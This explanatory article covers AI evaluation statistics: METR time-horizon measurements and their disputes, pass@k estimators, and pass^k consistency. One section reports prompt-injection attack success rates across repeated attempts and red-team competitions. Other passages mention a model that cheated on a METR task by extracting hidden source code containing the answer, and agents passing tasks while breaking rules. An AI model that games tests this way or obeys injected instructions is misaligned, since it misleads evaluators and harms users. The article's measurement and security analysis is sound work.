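To see which curve predicts best, METR left out each group of similar tasks in turn and predicted its results from the rest. The logistic curve with one slope for all systems did best, though the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic curves did nearly as well. This result favours METR's expectation of similar trends at all success rates, since it suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope is noise. It also suggests that the 19-second figure for Opus 4.6 is too pessimistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method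 to a website's collection of mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. Without such an explanation, results within the measured range give little guidance on which curve to trust beyond it.

Errors in the human times also bias the published 50% and 80% horizons in different directions. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best systems. One rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raise its 80% horizon to 76 minutes.

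The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR dropped the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks, including some that Opus 4.6 always solved and its predecessor rarely or never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate.

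Trends are steadier than single horizons because an error that affects all systems alike leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

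### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizon has drawn its own criticism, partly because people want to use it for practical decisions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls it the more useful figure for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. In the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with item response theory and concluded that the 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

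Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and Moss argued that METR's horizons were for tasks of typical difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing an hour-long task of typical difficulty. If half of all hour-long tasks are two units of log-odds easier and the other half two units harder, its success rates on the two halves are 98.5% and 55%, an average of 77%. The hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, because success on the easy ones can't go above 100%. A horizon for tasks of typical difficulty would therefore be too long for someone who hands over hour-long tasks without knowing which are hard.

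The arithmetic is right, but it does not match how METR draws its curve. METR's model has no separate term for a task's difficulty. METR fits the curve to the success rate on all tasks of a given length, easy and hard together, so a wide spread of difficulty makes the fitted slope flatter. The 70-minute figure for Opus 4.6 is already an average over hour-long tasks of varying difficulty.

METR's checks also suggest that the 80% horizon is not overstated tenfold. The most direct check used local regression, which estimates the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall shape for the curve. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes. If that were a tenfold overstatement, the true value would be about seven minutes, and it would be hard to explain how a method that mostly averages nearby results could be that far off. Across the alternative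 analyses that METR considered reasonable, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%.

METR concedes part of the criticism in its note on limitations. It recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with a large enough benchmark, because two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. It gives an error range for 50% horizons of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. METR also warns against delegating tasks to a model just because they fall within its horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

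Nguyen and Fithian tried two models with more flexible curves in October 2026. Both replace METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with one that can bend. The second also gives each task its own difficulty and averages over the spread of difficulties, as Moss's argument requires. They divided the 79 groups of related tasks into five parts and predicted the results in each part from the other four. Both models did better than METR's logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve measures of accuracy, including those for the 80% horizon, although some of the margins could be due to chance.

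Researchers found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that succeeds about 80% of the time across the 2-to-30-minute range could have an 80% horizon anywhere in that range, and a tiny improvement could move its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

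Much of the gain in accuracy came from older systems with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizon estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. If METR had overstated 80% horizons tenfold for every system, a model that averages over difficulty should have improved the predictions for strong systems just as much. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that nobody knows whether the relationship will stay close to a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Another flat or steep stretch there would distort future horizon estimates, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it.

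### Comparing with people instead of a fixed rate

Any fixed success rate is somewhat arbitrary, because people fail too. METR calculates the length of a task only from successful attempts, so a task that every professional finished in four hours counts as the same length as one that half of them finished in four hours and the rest abandoned. When ErnestScribbler counted failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer, the horizons of AI systems rose by 28% to 47%.

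An alternative measure is the task length up to which an agent is at least as reliable as the person who would otherwise do the work. Suppose professionals complete 95% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, while an agent completes 90% and 65%. The agent's 80% horizon is then well below eight hours, which suggests it is unfit for eight-hour tasks, yet it does them more reliably than the professionals. On one-hour tasks, the agent passes the 80% mark but fails twice as often as the professionals.

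The comparison also works better for very capable systems. An agent that matched people at every task length would have no finite horizon on this measure, as one might expect of a system that can replace them. Its 80% horizon would still end at the length where human success falls to 80%. Current agents may be far from matching people at every length. Ord found that human success in METR's data falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies, which could mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes.

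A fair human success rate is hard to find. METR says in its note that its professionals often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and it left those attempts out of its time estimates. A company's own staff, who know the work and have colleagues to ask, would probably fail less often than contractors new to the problem. A fair rate also depends on who would otherwise do the work, so it cannot provide a single public number for each AI system.

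METR cites research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at 0.5% to 1%. Most individuals would not meet a requirement of 99.9% success, and organisations that need that rate reach it by having people check one another's work. A fixed rate still makes sense when the consequences of failure determine how many failures are acceptable, since a wrong dose does a patient the same harm whether an AI or a nurse makes the mistake.

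### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best systems reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs, since any cheating it missed would be wrongly labelled as success.

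Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, while METR's note gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. The four-month figure is the pace of recent models.

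Results were weaker on work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nonetheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear pass or fail and a credible estimate of how long the task takes a person, and open-ended research often provides neither.

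### Work inside AI companies

Two days earlier, OpenAI had published data on tasks that its employees delegate to its models. On tasks of two to four hours, the models succeeded without assistance 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. The success rate doubled, the error rate fell by 30%, from 77% to 54%, and the odds of success nearly tripled. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on this work than on METR's original tasks.

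METR's formula gives rough estimates of the corresponding horizons. With a task length of 2.8 hours, the middle of the range, OpenAI's newer success rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours if the slope is 1, or 2.2 hours if it is 0.6. The implied 80% horizon is 36 minutes with the steeper slope and 13 minutes with the flatter one. The March figure implies a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes with the steeper slope and 23 minutes with the flatter one. After its correction that month, METR put the 50% horizon of another company's model, Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, which is roughly 14 to 32 times as long.

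In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data and similar data from Google to criticize forecasts that extend METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

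The METR horizons in Naam's comparison are estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly, because the newest models are beyond the range that the old suite could measure reliably. An 80% horizon estimated this way includes error from converting scores to horizons as well as uncertainty about the slope. The uncertainty about the slope alone was enough to change the OpenAI estimate above by a factor of almost three.

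METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than to the work of an experienced employee. OpenAI's tasks come from people who know the project. If insiders work three times as fast as newcomers, a six-hour task by METR's measure takes them two hours, and a 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold. METR had also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a large gap between benchmark tasks and office work is consistent with what it has said about its own measure.

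OpenAI's figures on growth are less favourable to Naam than the ratios suggest. The implied 50% horizon rose threefold to sixfold from March, depending on the slope. Doubling every four months would produce a fourfold rise in the eight months to November. Growth at 80% may have been slower, as Naam reports, but four months is a short period, and employees choose what to delegate. Success rates will understate progress if employees hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid what the models do badly.

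Naam's criticism is strongest against forecasts that treat METR's horizons as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. When extrapolations of METR's trend implied far longer horizons for the best systems, OpenAI's models were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that employees gave them. For a manager deciding what to delegate, a record of how often models succeed and fail on the company's own tasks is better evidence than a horizon from someone else's benchmark.

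## At least one success in k attempts (pass@k)

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Larger values of k are relevant because users can often let an AI agent try a task several times and keep a result that works. Attackers can also try again after each failure, and some AI developers now report attack success rates for different numbers of attempts.

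### Estimating pass@k

If the trials at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. It follows that:

pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of trials. The most direct method is to run k trials on each task and count the tasks with at least one success. Each task then contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the result varies a lot between runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced a steadier method. They ran 200 trials on each task, for values of k up to 100, and calculated how often k of those trials, chosen at random, would include a success.

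Suppose that c of n trials succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k trials that one can pick from n. The n − c failed trials form C(n − c, k) groups without any success, so the share of groups with at least one success is:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If 3 of 10 trials succeed and k is 5, then 21 of the 252 possible groups of five trials contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

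Chen and colleagues' formula is equivalent to drawing five of the ten trials without putting any back. After one failure is drawn, six of the remaining nine trials are failures, then five of eight, and so on. The shortcut of raising the observed failure rate to the fifth power and subtracting from 1 gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, because it puts each trial back before the next draw, so the same failure can be drawn repeatedly.

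The shortcut is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test differs from the true value. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, so the true pass@5 is 83%. The shortcut is correct if three of the ten trials succeed, but the number of successes varies by chance. With one success it gives 41%, which is 42 points too low, and with five it gives 97%, which is only 14 points too high. The low results outweigh the high ones, so the shortcut averages 76%. Chen and colleagues' estimator averages 83%, although it can still be wrong for any single set of trials, as the 92% would be here.

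### Tasks of different difficulty

How fast pass@k grows with k depends on how success rates differ between tasks. The table shows three invented systems that all have a pass@1 of 50%.

| Chance of success on each task | 1 trial | 2 trials | 10 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
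| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row applies the one-task formula to the average success rate, which gives the highest pass@k possible for that average. Any variation in difficulty between tasks lowers pass@k, because extra trials are wasted on easy tasks and rarely help on very hard ones.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this growth for up to 10,000 trials per task. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one trial each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, an agent based on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one trial each and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved with one trial. But the Pythia family of models solved none of the programming problems,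 even with 10,000 trials.

For many models and tasks, the results followed a power law:

−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the failure rate. Under a power law, multiplying the number of trials by ten divides that failure rate by the same factor each time. In the second row of the table, for example, b is 1, and going from 10 trials to 100 cuts the failure rate from 9% to 1%.

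This is puzzling because the chance that every trial fails shrinks much faster on any single task. If a task has a 50% chance of success, each extra trial halves the chance that all trials have failed, so ten more trials cut it about a thousandfold. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed the exponential decline on individual tasks, using the Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems and the results of attacks on leading models with 159 harmful prompts. The power law comes from a tail of very hard tasks. After 100 trials, a system has almost certainly solved a task with a 10% success rate, but there is still about a 90% chance that it has failed every trial of a task with a 0.1% success rate. As k grows, the remaining failures come from harder and harder tasks, so the average improves more slowly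 than any single task does.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the tasks' success rates are concentrated near zero in a particular way. This explains why attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct were an exception in earlier data, succeeding faster than a power law predicts. Every harmful prompt worked within the attempts allowed, and there was no tail of very hard cases.

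The result also lets testers forecast pass@k for large k with less compute, by fitting a curve to the tasks' single-trial success rates and calculating pass@k from it. In simulations, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the pass@k values. But with 1,000 trials per task, a success rate of one in 10,000 usually looks the same as zero, so the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve in that range, much as a 99% time horizon depends on the curve chosen to extend METR's data.

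### When a user can benefit from repeated trials

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k answers. On HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming problems, a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% with one trial. With 100 trials, at least one answer passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Without running the tests, the researchers solved 44.5% by submitting whichever of the 100 answers the model gave the highest average probability. Most of the gain from 100 trials therefore required a way to check the answers.

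Brown and colleagues found a wider gap in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 trials per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to select the correct answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand trials. The best of these methods selected the correct answer for 40.50% of problems with 100 trials and only 41.41% with 10,000.

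Pass@k is a realistic measure when wrong attempts are cheap and a checker can pick out the right one. A programmer with a good set of tests can discard faulty code automatically, and a mathematician can run a proof through a proof checker. Several attempts with one model can even cost less than a single attempt with another. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80, while one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

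Pass@k overstates how useful a system is when the user gets only one attempt, such as a customer who asks a chatbot about a refund, or when the user can't tell which answer is right. If a person has to check every answer, the work can outweigh the benefit. At a success rate of 1% per trial, a user has a 63% chance of getting at least one good draft out of 100, but may have to read all 100 to find it. Some failed attempts, such as a payment to the wrong account, also do lasting damage. For a business that needs every attempt to work, pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, is a more relevant measure.

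Faults in the checker matter more as k grows. Suppose a system can't solve a task, but the tests wrongly accept 1% of its answers. After 100 independent trials, it has a 63% chance of appearing to have solved the task. Guessing has a similar effect, since someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks gave inconsistent results when run more than once on the same code. Removing those tasks left the overall results about the same. They also read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and judged more than 90% of it sound, which suggests that lucky guesses were not the main reason for success on those problems.

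### Training that raises pass@1 but not pass@k

Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models' pass@k on several mathematics benchmarks before and after this training. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

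An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on each trial. After training, it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others. Training raises pass@1 from 5% to 60%, but the original model's pass@k exceeds 60% at 18 trials and reaches 99% at 100 trials, while the trained model's stays at 60%. The trained model is far more dependable on most tasks, but it no longer produces the approaches that occasionally solved the rest.

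*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites research linking the real effect to a similar loss of variety in the models' answers. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory in which a model uses a shared set of strategies across many problems. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that earn the most reward. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, other strategies become rarer, including some that may be the only way to solve an unusual problem. According to the paper, every gain in pass@1 therefore comes with a lower pass@k at large k. This result applies to an idealised model of training, so it does not establish how large the drop is for any particular system.

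Developers can also train for pass@k directly. A method in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) uses Chen and colleagues' estimator as the reward for a group of answers to the same problem. With ten answers and k set to 5, the method reinforces a correct answer about three times as strongly when it is the only correct one as when three are correct. A second or third correct answer adds little to the chance of at least one success, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

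The trained models in the 2025 comparison are better for a user who gets one answer. The original models' results at large k matter more to someone who can check hundreds of answers, or to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can ever produce a dangerous answer.

### Rankings and uncertainty

The ranking of two systems can also reverse as k grows. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists published HumanEval results for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and Meta's Code-LLaMA-Python-13B. OpenAI's model led by 47.0% to 43.3% on pass@1, but Meta's led by 77.4% to 74.9% on pass@10 and by 94.1% to 92.1% on pass@100. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so none of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance.

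Settings can affect the order too. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because 100 answers are more likely to include a correct one if they are more varied. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one value of k.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that the measure produces unstable rankings when trials are few, and proposes a Bayesian replacement, which gives an average and a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the test, the average after c successes in n trials is:

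estimated success rate = (c + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For 3 successes in 10 trials, this gives 33%, with a 95% credible interval from about 11% to 61%. Putting the ends of that interval into the one-task formula gives a pass@5 between 44% and 99%. The estimate of 92% from the same ten trials does not show this uncertainty. Averaging over many tasks reduces it.

With this starting assumption, the Bayesian method ranks models in the same order as their average success rates. That makes it a good replacement for pass@k when the aim is to find which model is more accurate per attempt. It does not by itself show which model is better for someone who can make 100 attempts, because ranking by pass@100 can give a different order.

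### Attackers who try again

Pass@k is often a realistic measure in security, because an attacker needs only one success and can often tell when an attack has worked. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1% in 10 attempts, 10% in 100 and 63% in 1,000.

Several system cards report attack success in this form for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The table takes its results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The Opus 4.6 figures are for an agent operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column gives the success rate calculated from the one-attempt rate as if every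 attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| System | Success in 1 attempt | Number of attempts (k) | Success within k attempts | Implied by the one-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

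The measured rates at larger k are all lower than the simple formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Applying the formula to the average one-attempt rate would therefore overstate the risk from repeated attacks here. Reporting only the one-attempt rate would understate that risk, since attacks on the same version of Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with repeated attempts.

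The last three rows come from one benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, so readers can compare them. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 16 times Opus 5's with one attempt and 10 times with fifteen, while the difference between them grew from 2.9 to 18 percentage points. Anthropic was reporting on a competitor, and the setups differed. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other companies' public systems may have had some.

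In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on an updated version of the benchmark, with more scenarios and attacks. The success rates were 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. Opus 5's rate for fifteen attempts was 4.8% on this version, compared with 2.0% on the earlier version in July, so figures from different versions are not comparable. The new tests also included a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model.

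Anthropic's rate of 0.07% for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be 20% at the lower rate and 81% at the higher one.

The same system card shows that models can rank differently depending on the measure. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and Anthropic reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These results are for models that reason before answering, with a safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

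| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the most robust by attempts and Sonnet 5 by scenarios. The attacker succeeded about half as often per attempt against Opus 5 as against Fable 5, but Opus 5 was the only model it beat in every scenario. Differences of one scenario could easily be due to chance. The rates in the first column vary nearly threefold, while the counts in the second range only from 35 to 40, because with 200 attempts the attacker succeeds at least once in almost every scenario. The second column therefore barely separates the models, but it does show that none of them would reliably stop this attacker.

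The attacker's skill can matter more than the number of attempts. Two versions of the automated attacker each made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 5 without the safeguard. The earlier version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.9%. Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and real attackers risk detection when they keep trying.

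Attempts can also be spread over many targets. If someone sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people whose agents each have a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the results are independent. But the chance of at least one success depends on whether they are. If all the agents react identically, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 obey and a 99.9% chance that none do. The attacker is then much less likely to succeed at all than if the results were independent, but a success would be a thousand times as damaging as a single agent obeying.

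Public competitions give totals instead of results for a fixed k. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in a Gray Swan competition, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. In an earlier challenge, according to Gray Swan, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the lowest attack success rate, 1.47%, but there were still 1,613 successful attacks in 110,089 conversations. OpenAI's o3 had fewer successful attacks, 349, but a higher rate, 2.50%, because people attacked it in far fewer conversations.

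A long run of failed attacks is also hard to interpret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6. More than 6,000 emails failed. If the attempts had been independent and each had a 0.05% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been 95%, which suggests that the true rate was lower. But the attempts were not independent, because the assistant at first handled emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the emails that followed. It also noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Willison (2026) adds that 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. In the Opus 4.6 tests reported by VentureBeat, the same model resisted all 200 attempts in one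 coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, it was breached within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

Some developers do not publish enough data for these comparisons. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta reported results on a public benchmark but did not break them down by number of attempts. Readers cannot tell from a single score how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts, because two systems with the same one-attempt rate can differ widely after 100 attempts.

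## Success in every attempt (pass^k) and consistency

Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. It is useful when an AI agent needs to succeed every time, such as when a company uses one to handle the same kind of request every day. Pass^k equals the ordinary success rate when k is 1 and falls as k grows. Pass@k rises with k because it requires only one success, which is all that an attacker who can keep trying needs.

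### Estimating pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, the test of customer service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a lamp for a less bright one. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's rules and uses tools to change its database. A trial succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. The customer words the request differently in each trial, so pass^k on τ-bench measures how reliably an agent handles the same problem across different conversations.

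If the trials at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass^k for one task = p^k

As with pass@k, testers estimate this from n trials, c of which succeed. The estimator is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If 8 of 10 trials succeed and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. A shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 33%. This shortcut is too high on average, while the corresponding one for pass@k is too low. For example, if the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^5 is 33%. Over many sets of ten trials, the group-counting estimate averages 33%, but the shortcut averages 41%, because sets with nine or ten successes raise its average more than sets with seven or fewer lower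 it.

Testers need at least k trials per task, and more than k for a steady result, as with pass@k.

The best model in the 2024 paper, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time. The researchers read 40 failed trials and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, not to mistakes by the agent. An agent could also pass after breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

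### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose that System A has an 80% chance of success on every trial at every task, and that System B always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20. (They are not versions A and B of the running example.)

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 64% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| pass@2 | 96% | 80% |
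| pass@8 | almost 100% | 80% |

The systems are equally likely to succeed on one attempt at a randomly chosen task. System A is better for a user who can check each result and easily retry, because it completes every task in 1.25 attempts on average, while System B fails 20 of the tasks on every attempt.

If nobody checks the results, System B is better once the user knows which tasks it fails. One trial of each task is enough to identify those 20 tasks, which a person can then take over, leaving the other 80 to the system. Testing cannot reveal which of System A's future trials will fail.

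If both systems do all 100 tasks once a day for eight days, each fails about 160 of its 800 trials. System A's failures are spread over about 83 tasks, while System B fails the same 20 tasks every day. If each task belongs to a different customer, System A fails most customers once or twice, and System B fails a fifth of them every time.

Inconsistency can also be harmful in itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

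For a given success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, as for System A, and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails, as for System B. Real agents fall between these extremes.

### Tasks that always, sometimes or never succeed

Pass^k and pass@k together divide a benchmark into three groups of tasks. Pass^k is the expected share of tasks on which all k trials succeed, and 1 − pass@k is the share on which all k fail. The remaining tasks have mixed results.

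The table shows this division for two coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and for a third agent from *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026). The third agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and the researchers tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

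| Agent | Trials (k) | All succeed | Mixed | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (coding) | 5 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 (coding) | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 (computer use) | 10 | about 36% | about 42% | about 22% |

DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 12% in none. The actual shares are much larger, so most of its results were repeatable. But it solved more than twice as many tasks occasionally as it solved every time.

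Bjarnason and colleagues summarize their results as gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between the best and worst case, but that figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

Reporting only a model's best result hides mixed outcomes across runs. Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 on the expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, but Qwen's scores varied too much between runs for its best to be reproducible.

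### Why identical trials end differently

Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and every choice affects the ones that follow. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated trials token by token. With ordinary settings, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview trials had diverged by the fifth token. At temperature zero, half had still diverged by the 56th token.

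In one case, a Qwen model at temperature zero received the same request in two trials: to change part of Django, a widely used web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one trial and "Let me check" in the other. In the first trial, the model searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

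Setting the temperature to zero also lowered some agents' success rates. DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one agent program fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero, apparently because some randomness had helped it find solutions.

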